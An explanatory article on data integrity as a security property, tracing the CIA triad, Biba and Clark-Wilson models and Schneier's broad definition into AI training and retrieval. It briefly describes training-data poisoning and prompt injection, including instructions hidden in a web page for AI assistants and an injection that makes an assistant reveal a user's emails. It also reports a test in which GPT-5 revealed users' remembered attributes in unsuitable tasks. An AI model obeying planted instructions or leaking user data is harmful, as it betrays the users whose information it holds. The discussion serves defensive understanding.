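# Data integrity as a security property, and what it means for AI training and web content

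## What are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and how does web content reach an AI model?

Data integrity means that nobody has changed or destroyed the data without authorization. Specialists usually define computer security by integrity and two other properties, confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, and availability means that those people can reach it when they need to. The three properties are called the "CIA triad", after their initials.

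Integrity matters for artificial intelligence because large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn mostly from documents that their developers collected from the web. An assistant may also open web pages while it answers a question. Strangers write most of those pages and can change them at any time. Whether anyone altered a page, who wrote it, and whether it is true are separate questions, and a technique that answers one usually doesn't answer the others.

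### The three properties in one record

Suppose a patient's hospital record contains the line "Allergic to penicillin," and a clerk who has no part in the patient's care sends a copy of that line to the patient's employer. This breaks confidentiality. The record still has integrity because it is correct, and it is still available because the doctors can open it.

Suppose instead that someone changes the line to "No known allergies." Only integrity has failed, because nobody outside the hospital has learned anything and the record still opens as quickly as before. If the server breaks down during the night, the line is still correct and private, but availability has failed because the doctor on duty cannot read it.

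When the server is down, the doctor knows it and can ask the patient or choose a drug from another family. The leak does not affect how she treats the patient. The altered record gives her no reason to hesitate, so she prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

These properties can overlap. If someone deletes the record, integrity fails because the usual definitions cover destruction as well as alteration. Availability also fails unless the hospital has a backup.

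### The official definition

American federal law defines these terms for government agencies. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (title 44, section 3552) describe integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction, and includes ensuring information nonrepudiation and authenticity". Authenticity means that data comes from its stated source. In the hospital, an entry under Dr. Okafor's name is authentic if it came from her. Non-repudiation means that the author cannot later credibly deny having produced the data. If the entry turns out to be wrong, Dr. Okafor cannot credibly tell an inquiry that somebody else wrote it.

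Congress put both under integrity, but they go beyond whether the words have changed. An anonymous note can sit untouched in a file for thirty years, and so can a forged one. Truth is a further matter again. If Dr. Okafor meant to type "penicillin" and typed "aspirin", the record is unaltered, authentic and wrong. (Some definitions of integrity do take in accuracy, which brings in a different set of problems.)

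The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards for the rest of the government, built a rating scheme on the same wording, which it took from an earlier section of the code that Congress has since repealed. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199, an agency asks of each type of information how much harm would follow if each property failed. "Low" stands for a limited adverse effect, "moderate" for a serious one, and "high" for a severe or catastrophic one, which can include loss of life. The agency then writes the result as a security category, SC:

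SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

A hospital that used this scale would have good reason to rate its allergy records "high" for integrity, since a wrong entry can kill.

In one of NIST's worked examples, an organization with public information on a web server finds no potential impact from a loss of confidentiality, because the information is already public, and a moderate impact from a loss of either integrity or availability. In another, sensor readings that control power distribution at a large military installation are rated "not applicable" for confidentiality and "high" for both integrity and availability. A footnote allows "not applicable" only for confidentiality, so the scheme allows for information that anyone may read but treats unauthorized changes to any information as having some impact. The scheme fits a wiki awkwardly, because its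 owners invite strangers to edit and it is hard to say which edits are unauthorized.

### Where the triad came from

The three-part division is older than the statute. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which dealt with computers that many people used at once, sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. It credited these categories to security specialists, citing 1973 work by J. Anderson. Its examples of denial of use include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. The scheme was still in use in 2020, when *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) presented confidentiality, integrity and availability as the "three pillars of information security".

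Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 remarks apply to the web with little change. An intruder can alter information without seeing it. The intruder may also be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which they called the biggest complication of all. They used "unauthorized" to mean contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. On a hospital's own computer that person is easy to name, and on the web it is the page's publisher. A publisher who rewrites a page therefore makes an authorized change, whatever the effect on people who relied on the old text.

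Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "integrity" differently in that paper. Together with "reliability", it was their admittedly arbitrary label for keeping storage and computing dependable when a component or program fails by accident, which they did not count as protection. They also left out safeguards against mistakes in writing or using programs, because a safeguard that a person can deliberately bypass has little value against an attack. Tools for checking data also differ in whether they catch only accidental changes or deliberate ones too.

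### Checksums, hashes, codes and signatures

These tools let a reader detect changes to a file, but they don't prevent them. The *integrity* entry in NIST's online glossary collects more than twenty definitions from different documents. The ones for cryptography reflect this limit, since they require that nobody has modified or deleted the data in a way that is both unauthorized and undetected.

A checksum is a short number computed from data to detect accidental changes. Suppose a clinic sends allergies to a hospital as four-digit codes, and 7314 stands for penicillin. With the code, the clinic sends the sum of its digits, 15. If a faulty line turns the 7 into a 1, the hospital's computer gets a sum of 9 instead of 15 and requests the code again. But if someone swaps the last two digits, 7341 still adds up to 15, and the hospital records a different allergy. Checksums in real use, such as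 the CRC-32 value inside a ZIP file, detect swaps and nearly all other accidental changes. However, their formulas are public and simple, so a person who alters a file can calculate a few extra bytes to add that will restore the original checksum.

A cryptographic hash removes that weakness. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one letter in the file changes about half of those bits. Other files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than possible hashes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one. Trying files at random until one matched a given hash would take about 2^256 attempts.

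Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can replace both the record and the hash beside it can substitute a false record and a matching hash. The hash protects the hospital only if it arrives by a route that this person does not control, such as a phone call from the clinic.

A message authentication code, or MAC, uses a secret key to compute a tag for a message. The clinic and the hospital share a key *k*, and the clinic computes the tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m*. The hospital repeats the computation and compares its result with *t*. An outsider without *k* cannot produce a valid tag for a new message. But the hospital also holds *k* and could have produced the tag itself, so a valid tag will not persuade a court that the clinic wrote the record.

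A digital signature uses two keys. The clinic signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. ComplianceForge's *what is integrity in security*, a vendor's guide, describes this as binding a hash to an identity. Readers can trust the binding only as far as they have good reason to believe that the public key belongs to the clinic, and it fails if someone steals the private key.

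In the table below, the clinic sends the record and the check value over the same line, and "yes" means the check exposes the problem.

| What happens | Checksum | Hash | MAC | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty line garbles one character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider rewrites the record and replaces the check value | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital employee who holds the shared key rewrites the record and blames the clinic | No | No | No | Yes |
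| An outsider resends last year's record, from before the doctors found the allergy | No | No | No | No |
| The clinic's doctor typed the wrong drug | No | No | No | No |

An old record that is sent again still passes a signature check, because the record was genuine and its signature stays valid even after the facts change. Dates and version numbers help to identify outdated records, as do public append-only logs, which rest on a structure called a Merkle tree. Cryptography cannot detect a typing error made before the record was signed.

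For example, the government's PDF of section 3552 ends with a statement in which the Government Publishing Office attests that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated". The statement is dated March 12, 2026, and is apparently part of the PDF's digital signature. A reader who verifies the signature can confirm that the file matches what the Office released, but not that the Office's staff copied the statute correctly before releasing it.

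### From a web page to a model

NIST's *data integrity* entry applies the property to data in storage, during processing and in transit. A web page passes through all three states on its way into a model. Suppose the hospital publishes a page of advice with the sentence "Patients with a penicillin allergy should not take amoxicillin."

The hospital's web staff and the company that hosts the site can both change the page while it is on the server. If the hospital stops paying for its domain name, the next person to register the name can put any text at the same address. Staff might notice an odd sentence if they reread old pages.

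A crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links to download more, then collects the page. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of billions of pages. The crawler stores whatever the server sends at that moment, and the server's operator can send it something different from what patients see in their browsers. Hospital staff have little occasion to look at the stored copy, and the people who run the crawler have no particular reason to know what the page contained the day before. Some datasets, especially of images, hold only web addresses, so every user downloads the material again, perhaps years later.

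The stored page mixes text with layout instructions, so the developer runs software that extracts the running text and discards menus and scripts. This software makes mistakes, such as losing a table of drug names or keeping words that the layout hides from human readers. A hash or signature on the original page also can't verify the extracted text, because that text is a different string of bytes. A check on exact bytes fails for a harmless conversion just as it does for a malicious edit. To link the text to the original page, the developer has to keep the original file and a record of every step since, known as the text's provenance.

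The developer then filters the data, using rules and small classifier programs to remove duplicates, spam, unwanted languages and text that scores badly for quality. The filters mostly measure how a document reads, and the page would read just as well if somebody deleted the word "not" from the hospital's sentence. The team that writes the filters and anyone else with write access to the developer's storage can also change the data at this stage. Employees read samples, but if they read 10,000 documents out of a billion, a given page has a one in 100,000 chance of being among them.

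A developer can hash the finished dataset and should then notice if anyone alters it. But the hash won't reveal anything that was already wrong with the hospital's page when the crawler copied it.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where p is the probability the model assigned to token x_t given the tokens before it. Every sentence in the dataset, including the hospital's, changes the parameters slightly, but the parameters don't record which documents changed them. From this stage on, developers find problems mostly by observing the model's behavior, and deleting the page from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on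 it.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and tasks that software can score. This dataset is much smaller than the pretraining data, so employees can read more of it. The developer also usually knows whether the data came from staff, contractors, users who rate answers, or another model. Any of these sources can supply bad data. Web text can also enter at this stage, when a contractor or a model bases an example answer on a web page.

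Retrieval gives a model web content without changing its parameters. When a user asks whether amoxicillin is safe with a penicillin allergy, the assistant's software searches for relevant pages and copies their text into the model's input next to the question. Whoever controls the page at that moment, or controlled it when the search engine last copied it, determines the text the model receives. The developer has usually had no chance to inspect the page beforehand. The user may notice a bad sentence by opening the link, if the server sends the browser the same text it sent the assistant.

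The two routes also differ in timing. A sentence that enters through training may take months to have any effect, but it then stays for the life of that model and reaches all its users. Retrieved text can affect the next answer, and a correction can take effect just as quickly unless the system uses a cached copy. The model receives the retrieved page and the user's question as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers between them, but the model has to learn what the markers mean during training.

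## How have security researchers defined integrity?

The U.S. Code's definition of integrity doesn't specify which programs may change which data, so an engineer can't build a secure computer from it alone. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers wrote rules exact enough for a computer to enforce. Kenneth Biba's strictest rules stop trusted programs from reading untrusted data, while David Clark and David Wilson's rules let outside data in if an approved program has checked it. Donn Parker, who collected thousands of cases of computer abuse, objected to how specialists used the word "integrity" and wanted authenticity to be a separate property.

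### Rules for keeping secrets

Biba's rules adapted an earlier model of confidentiality. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. In the model that grew out of their work at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the American government, every running program and file has a security level, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. A program may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's ("no read up"), and may write to a file only if the file's level is no lower than the program's ("no write down").

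The write rule protects against programs that contain hidden code. A general with a Top Secret clearance surely has the right to send an unclassified memo, but a program that the general runs may secretly copy war plans into a file anyone can read. With both rules in force, information can move only to levels that are at least as secret, even if some programs are hostile.

### Biba's integrity levels

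MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Biba wrote for the Air Force, describes a case that secrecy levels handle badly. A database of interstate transportation routes is useful to many routine programs, so its secrecy level should be low. But logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow all programs with the lowest clearance, and no others, to write to a file at the lowest level. Biba therefore gave integrity its own levels.

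For Biba, part of a computer system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to "a well-defined code of behavior". His definition doesn't require the code to be a good one. He assumed that someone had already checked that a program worked properly, and asked how to stop other people from corrupting it afterwards.

An administrator sets a file's integrity level by the damage that sabotage could do, and a program's level mainly by how far its user can be trusted. If il(s) is the level of program s and il(o) is the level of file o, Biba's "strict integrity" policy has these rules:

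- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o) ("no read down").
- s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s) ("no write up").
- s may call on another program t only if il(t) ≤ il(s).

Suppose a hospital assigns level 3 to its allergy records and the program that updates them, and level 1 to visitors' website comments and the program that collects them. The write rule stops the comment program from changing an allergy record. The read rule stops the records program from reading the comments. Biba compared the danger of a hostile program overwriting data to an attack with a knife. He compared the danger of a trusted program acting on false data to poison hidden in food, because the trusted program then does the damage itself.

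Biba proved that these rules stop information from passing from a lower-integrity file to a higher-integrity one, even through a chain of programs. Suppose program s₁ reads file o₁ and writes to file o₂. The read rule gives il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁) and the write rule gives il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁), so il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁). If another program reads o₂ and writes to o₃, the same step gives il(o₃) ≤ il(o₂), and this extends to a chain of any length. The rules rely on the assigned levels, so they offer no protection if the administrator labels a visitor's comment level 3 by mistake.

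The directions are the reverse of those for secrecy because the harm travels the other way. A secret leaks when information moves from a Top Secret file to an Unclassified one, whereas a record goes bad when information moves from an untrusted file into a trusted one. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, presented Bell and LaPadula's model as a way to enforce a policy on information flow, and Biba's strict policy is the same kind of policy with the order turned around. The MITRE report makes this explicit by giving everything a pair of levels, sl for secrecy and il for integrity, and ordering the pairs like this:

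(sl, il) ≤ (sl′, il′) exactly when sl ≤ sl′ and il′ ≤ il

A computer that applies the secrecy rules to these pairs enforces both policies at once. The drawback is that a program can both read and write a file only if its secrecy and integrity levels both match the file's.

### The low-water mark and looser policies

Biba also described a "low-water mark" policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted file it has read. After program s reads file o, its new level is:

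il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

If the hospital's records program opens a visitor's comment, it falls from level 3 to level 1 and can no longer write to the allergy records. It stays there until someone restarts it, even if it opened the comment by accident. Biba called this "rather disagreeable", since a program can lock itself out of files it needs for its job. He also considered lowering a file's level when a low-level program writes to it. He thought this unsuitable because careless use would reduce everything to the lowest level, and the rule would reveal improper changes but not prevent them.

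The table compares these policies with two looser ones from the same report.

| Policy | A program may read | A program may write to | Effect of reading less trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Files at or below its secrecy level | Files at or above its secrecy level | The policy doesn't cover this |
| Strict integrity | Files at or above its integrity level | Files at or below its integrity level | The computer refuses the read |
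| Low-water mark | Any file | Files at or below its current integrity level | The program's level falls |
| Ring | Any file | Files at or below its fixed integrity level | None, so the program must check the data itself |
| Low-water mark, audit only | Any file | Any file | The computer records possible corruption but blocks nothing |

Biba recommended strict integrity because it gave as much protection as was practical and was easy to understand. He suggested the ring policy for users who would find strict integrity too cumbersome. He also warned that integrity levels guard against malice but do little about accidents. For example, a clerk whose program has the right level can still enter the wrong drug.

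### Clark and Wilson's rules for business

Businesses also have to worry about mistakes and fraud by authorized users. Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, started from this problem in a 1987 paper that compared commercial and military security policies. They argued that military policy was mainly about preventing disclosure, whereas a company's first concern is to stop anyone, including authorized employees, from changing records in ways that lose assets or falsify the accounts. A company may lose some business if a competitor reads its stock list, but if the list is wrong, the company may not notice that someone is stealing from the warehouse.

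Clark and Wilson didn't deny that companies have secrets, but they based their case on accounting practice, which had relied on controls against fraud and error since long before computers. That is good evidence about banks and wholesalers, but a company whose main asset is an unpublished formula might have different priorities. Their paper soon led computer scientists, auditors' groups and government bodies to sponsor a three-day meeting in October 1987, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes.

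The model divides data into "constrained data items", whose integrity the company wants to protect, and "unconstrained data items", which include anything that arrives from outside. Only approved programs, called "transformation procedures", may change constrained items. Other programs, called "integrity verification procedures", check that the constrained items are in a valid state.

Double-entry bookkeeping shows how these parts work together. When the hospital buys $500 of amoxicillin on credit, its bookkeeper records a $500 debit to inventory and a $500 credit to the account for money owed to suppliers. The ledger is a constrained item, and it is valid only if total debits equal total credits. A verification procedure checks this by adding up both columns. Employees can't edit the ledger directly, but they can run a transformation procedure called "record a purchase," which writes both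 entries or neither. If the books balanced before the purchase, they still balance after it, because both totals have risen by $500. If every approved transformation procedure preserves the balance, any sequence of them does too.

A balanced ledger doesn't prove that the drugs arrived, because a dishonest clerk could record a fictitious purchase with matching entries and send the payment to a friend. Clark and Wilson addressed this with separation of duty, which divides a job among several people so that no one can complete it alone. One employee orders the drugs, another records the delivery, and a third approves payment after comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice, so the clerk would need accomplices. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* adds that business data describes things outside the computer, so someone can count the boxes and the money and compare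 them with the records.

The computer enforces this with a list of which users may run which procedures on which data, rather than by comparing levels. Someone must examine each procedure and certify that it keeps valid data valid. Someone must also certify that the list keeps duties separate. A person who can certify a procedure may not run it, and every procedure must record enough detail in an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

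A supplier's invoice starts out as unconstrained data. A transformation procedure may process it only if the certifier has established that the procedure either converts any possible input into valid constrained data or rejects it. An invoice for "five hundred" or for −500 dollars must not corrupt the ledger. In Biba's terms, an accepted invoice moves from a low integrity level to a high one, which strict integrity forbids. Clark and Wilson allowed this because businesses need outside data to trade.

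### Parker's case for a separate authenticity

Clark and Wilson's definition of integrity covers whether the books are in order, not only whether anyone has altered them. Parker, a researcher at SRI International in California, objected to a different broadening of the term. In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (1995), he complained that specialists used "integrity" to include authenticity. He also drew on more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse to argue that the CIA triad left out real losses. He added authenticity, utility and possession to the triad, and argued for the six properties again in his 1998 book *Fighting Computer Crime*. Other writers named the list the "Parkerian hexad".

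Utility means usefulness. If a company encrypts its only copy of a file and loses the key, it still has the file but can't use it. Possession means control over the data. Burglars who steal a company's encrypted tapes and demand a ransom have taken control of the data even if they never read it.

Parker illustrated a loss of authenticity with a book distributor who obtained a text on disk from an obscure publisher, replaced the publisher's name with a famous one, and sold the printed book abroad. He held that the book kept its integrity because it was complete and sound, but that it wasn't an authentic book from the famous publisher. His example of lost integrity was an accounting program that its maker delivered without the part that catches duplicate payments, which let an accountant embezzle money. The program was authentic because it came from its maker, but it was incomplete. Parker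 wanted separate names for these properties because he thought people who plan defenses from a shorter list will overlook some of the controls they need.

The usual alternative is to keep three properties and define integrity more broadly, as Congress did when it put authenticity under integrity. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024) similarly defines integrity for training data as proof that the data comes from a trustworthy source. Under a broad definition, Parker's distributor did violate integrity, because he changed the publisher's name without permission. A defender of the triad can also say that losing a file's key makes the file unavailable, and that the burglars made the tapes unavailable to their owner. Parker's claim that each loss violates "one and only one" property therefore depends on his own definitions, which he took from Webster's dictionary.

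Parker ended his argument by sorting the six properties into pairs: availability with utility, integrity with authenticity, and confidentiality with possession. These pairs are close to the triad, so much of the disagreement is about labels. But the distinction between integrity and authenticity matters when choosing a tool, because a hash alone won't expose a forgery. Parker's "authenticity" also combines genuine origin with conformity to fact, and a signature can help only with origin.

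### Training a language model under Biba's rules

None of these researchers was writing about language models, so the following application of Biba's rules and Clark and Wilson's rules to training is an illustration rather than a method they proposed.

Suppose a developer gives its own code level 3, licensed medical textbooks level 2 and open web text level 1. Strict integrity would stop a training program at level 3 from reading either the textbooks or the web text. The low-water mark would let it read both, but its level would fall to 1, the lowest of the three, so the model it writes could be no higher than level 1. Biba treated running a program as a form of reading it, so the hospital's assistant software would also fall to level 1 when it loaded the model, and could no longer update an allergy record. If another developer trained a new model on the assistant's answers, that model would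 be at level 1 too.

One web page among a billion pages of textbooks lowers a model's integrity level as far as a dataset made entirely of web pages would, because the model gets the lowest level found in its training data. Nearly every large language model would therefore have the same level, and the label wouldn't help a hospital choose between them. The label would be a fair warning that some of the training data was untrusted, but it is too strict a rule for any assistant that has to change important records.

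Practical advice is looser than these formal rules. *Generative AI Models* (2024), guidance from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, recommends that developers ideally take training data only from trustworthy sources, which is close to "no read down". But it also recommends using diverse sources to limit how much any one attacker can influence the model, whereas under the low-water mark, adding sources can never raise the model's integrity level.

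The same difficulty arises when a trained model reads untrusted text. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) applies the low-water mark to a model's inputs, and *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that an agent would be useless if it had to treat its whole screen as untrusted.

### Training the same model under Clark and Wilson's rules

Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the crawled pages are unconstrained data, the training set is constrained data, and the developer's data filter is the transformation procedure that admits pages into the training set. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends filters for detecting poisoned content, meaning data that someone planted to change how a model behaves. Clark and Wilson's rule for outside data would require someone to certify that, for every possible page, the filter either produces valid text or rejects the page.

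Some of this is feasible. A certifier could confirm that the filter rejects damaged files, removes exact duplicates, and logs the address and hash of every page it accepts. The German guidance recommends a similar record of where data came from and which version of a model it went into. The developer could also separate duties by having one team write the filter and another certify it, so that a single dishonest engineer couldn't let in his own pages.

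The hospital's accountant can check an invoice against an order and a stack of boxes. But if someone deletes the word "not" from a page such as the hospital's advice on amoxicillin, a filter that sees only that page has nothing to check it against.

Cryptography could help with part of the certifier's job. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the data used in training differs from the raw data, because developers select some of the raw data and then convert it. It discusses mathematical proofs that could cover operations such as filtering. With such a proof, a developer could show an outsider that it ran a particular filter on particular pages. Someone would still have to decide whether it was the right filter. A certifier checking a ledger can start from the rule that debits equal credits, but has no comparable rule for deciding whether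 a web page is valid.

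## Does integrity also require that data be accurate?

Under Clark and Wilson's rules, someone has to decide whether outside data is valid, and for a web page that comes close to deciding whether the page is true. Bruce Schneier, an American writer on computer security, and Davi Ottenheimer argue that accuracy is part of integrity. Integrity in the narrow sense rules out only unauthorized changes and deletions, but their broader definition also requires data to be accurate, complete and correctly processed from collection to deletion. Under that definition, a doctor who types the wrong drug into a patient's record causes an integrity failure, even if nobody attacked the hospital.

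### The case for the broad sense

*Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025) defines integrity to include accuracy, completeness and quality as well as the prevention of unauthorized changes, which it calls "the security angle". It counts the undo button as a simple integrity measure because undo prevents accidental loss. *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier, 2025) defends the wider definition by comparing integrity with privacy. A website that leaves personal data exposed has had a privacy breach even if nobody looked at the data. Similarly, he argues, a system that can't guarantee the accuracy of its data has had an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated the data.

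The two divided integrity into four kinds in another essay, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*.

| Kind | What it covers | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The quality and authenticity of data that enters a system | A single mistaken command set off Facebook's global outage in 2021 |
| Processing | Whether the system turns inputs into outputs correctly | A control-room process failed to refresh properly in the 2003 blackout, which affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada |
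| Storage | Whether data stays correct while a system stores or sends it | A corrupted database file led the Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing U.S. flights in 2023 |
| Contextual | Whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of its setting | A smart speaker listens to family conversations, and its maker uses them to build advertising profiles |

None of these examples involves an outside attacker.

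Schneier and Ottenheimer also divide the web's history into three eras. In the 1990s, "Web 1.0" put as much information online as possible, so availability came first. "Web 2.0" filled up with personal data, and confidentiality became the main concern. They expect integrity to matter most in "Web 3.0", a decentralized web on which AI agents act for people. An agent that pays bills or runs machinery can act on a false record and cause harm before anyone notices the error. That is a good reason to care about integrity now, but the history is very simplified. In 1987, before the web existed, Clark and Wilson argued that businesses should put integrity first.

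"Confidentiality" and "availability" have everyday adjectives, but "integrity" doesn't, so the two authors want to revive "integrous". The Oxford English Dictionary lists it as obsolete, with a quotation from 1657. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that Schneier used the word again in March 2026 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting. Gary Stoneburner, a reader of Schneier's blog, suggested "correct" instead. If he's right, integrity in the broad sense is close to what engineers already call correctness.

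Both authors worked for Inrupt, which sells digital wallets built on Solid, a protocol for personal data stores that their essay recommends. Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (2025) names Schneier as its chief of security architecture and Ottenheimer as its vice president of trust and digital ethics. The company used the essay to promote its wallets. Schneier has been open about the job, which he took in 2019 according to the *Entries Tagged "Inrupt"* on his blog. The connection doesn't count against their definition, but it is a reason to examine the recommendation separately. Giving patients control over access to their records, for example, doesn't ensure that the records list the right allergies.

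### Are most attacks on AI integrity attacks?

Schneier claims that "most of the attacks against AI systems are integrity attacks". His examples are small stickers on road signs that fool driverless cars, and prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document as if it were an instruction from its user. He includes any attack that manipulates a model's training data, inputs or outputs, the model itself, or the feedback it learns from.

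He offers no count of attacks, and the claim is partly true by definition, because most ways of attacking a model involve giving it something and his list covers nearly everything that goes in or comes out. The main exceptions are attacks such as copying the model's files or flooding its servers with requests. An injected instruction that makes an assistant reveal a user's emails would count as an integrity attack because of its method, although the user loses confidentiality.

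The narrow sense also has a gap. If a website's owner hides an instruction to AI assistants in his own page, he has made an authorized change, so the page still has integrity in the narrow sense and would pass a hash or signature check. A developer who worried only about tampering would miss this attack, which is a better argument for the broad sense than the claim about "most" attacks.

### The CrowdStrike outage

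CrowdStrike, a security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends Falcon new detection patterns in "channel files". On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

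CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The company's definition of one type of pattern had 21 inputs, but the code in Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early patterns of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never read it. The July file contained a pattern that used the field. CrowdStrike's validation program checked the file against the 21-input definition and passed it. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The company also hadn't released the file in stages, starting with a few machines. It replaced the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), which also states that the crash was unrelated to a cyberattack.

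Falcon could check integrity in the narrow sense. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the program verifies that it is talking to a CrowdStrike server and compares each channel file with its SHA-256 hash. The faulty file presumably passed both checks, since it came from CrowdStrike and nobody had altered it on the way.

At the RSA Conference, Schneier called the outage an integrity failure and said that integrity failures that cause widespread harm are security failures, even without a malicious actor. There are good reasons to agree. An attacker who slipped the same file into CrowdStrike's system would have crashed the same machines. Some of the company's repairs, such as testing every new pattern and releasing it to a few machines first, would also limit the damage from a malicious file. And specialists already count accidents as availability failures, such as when the hospital's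 server breaks down by itself, so it would be odd to require an attacker only for integrity.

Schneier used to separate accidents from security, writing in *Beyond Fear* (2003) that protecting assets from unintentional actions "is safety, not security". He explained that safety engineers plan for random faults, whereas security engineers also face an intelligent adversary who causes faults at the best moment for the attack. The distinction still matters when choosing a tool, since a checksum protects against transmission errors but not against forgery. Engineers can group accidents and attacks together as long as they test for them separately.

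It is also hard to say which data was inaccurate in this case. The pattern in the July file was valid under CrowdStrike's own definition, but the code that supplied 20 inputs didn't match it. The company corrected the code and made the validation program stricter. Schneier and Ottenheimer list the outage as a failure of processing integrity, which here means a software bug. The airlines lost availability, because their computers stopped working.

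### Can anyone test for accuracy?

The most direct criticism of the broad sense appeared in the comments under *The Age of Integrity* on Schneier's blog. Clive Robinson objected that integrity concerns whether data gets from one point to another without a meaningful change, so garbage that arrives unchanged has integrity. He added that checks on data can begin only after a sensor has turned something physical into data, so they can't show that the sensor was right. Another commenter, "lurker", replied that a whole system has to preserve integrity across that conversion too, and that this was the problem Schneier had posed. Robinson answered that the conversion always loses some information.

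Suppose the hospital keeps vaccines in a refrigerator with an electronic thermometer. To find out whether anyone has altered a stored reading *r*, a technician needs only the reading and a trusted hash *h*, and checks that

H(*r*) = *h*

To find out whether the reading was accurate to within half a degree, she needs the true temperature *T*, and checks that

|*r* − *T*| ≤ 0.5

She can't get *T* from the stored data, so she has to put a second, calibrated thermometer in the refrigerator. Robinson is therefore right that no check on the data alone can establish accuracy, but the hospital can still specify accuracy and test for it. Schneier and Ottenheimer similarly compare AI systems to scientific instruments that people must calibrate.

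Most web pages can't be checked against an independent measurement, the way one thermometer can be checked against another. A page may describe a battle in 1643, predict next year's rents or recommend a treatment on which doctors disagree. Schneier lists how to test and measure integrity among the open research problems. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), he and Barath Raghavan call for "semantic integrity", meaning checks on how a system interprets data as well as on the data itself. They ask, "how do you checksum a thought?" but don't give a method.

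Schneier's comparison with privacy is open to a further objection that neither commenter raised. It is reasonable to call a file that anyone could have read, or a record that anyone could have edited, a breach even before somebody takes advantage. But a record can be wrong even if the hospital has locked it perfectly. The comparison supports counting weak protection as a breach, but not an honest mistake.

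### Contextual integrity and privacy

The fourth kind of integrity, contextual integrity, comes from a theory of privacy. Nissenbaum introduced the term in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) for the requirement that people collect and share information in ways that suit the setting it came from. She was writing about public surveillance, which older theories of privacy did not address satisfactorily.

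*Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) lists five things an analyst has to identify about a flow of information to apply her theory: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. A clinic may send a record of a patient's allergy to her doctor for use in treatment. If a clerk sends the same record to the patient's employer, the recipient and the conditions are wrong, although the record is still accurate.

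The clerk's leak is a problem for the fourfold scheme. In the usual triad, it breaks confidentiality and leaves integrity intact. If integrity includes contextual integrity, the leak breaks both, and a hospital can no longer use the two words to tell a leaked record from a falsified one. (This objection, too, is separate from the published comments.) Schneier and Ottenheimer also apply "contextual integrity" loosely. Their examples of contextual integrity failures include biased pictures from the image generator Midjourney, which showed white men as CEOs whatever the user asked for. The bias may well be a serious fault, but it doesn't involve sharing anyone's information in the wrong setting.

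Schneier still counted contextual integrity as part of integrity in August 2026. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) cites CIMemories, which tests whether assistants that remember facts about a user reveal them only where appropriate. The test uses invented users with more than 100 attributes each, any of which may be necessary to reveal for one task and inappropriate for another. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of attributes that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times.

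CIMemories is some evidence against the complaint that the wide definition is untestable, because researchers measured one part of it as a percentage after someone had decided which facts suited which task. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider that decision the difficult part. They reviewed nine earlier studies of language models and found that eight had replaced Nissenbaum's idea of privacy with something simpler, such as blocking sensitive data or complying with a law. Applying her theory also requires judging whether the existing norms are legitimate, which a percentage can't settle.

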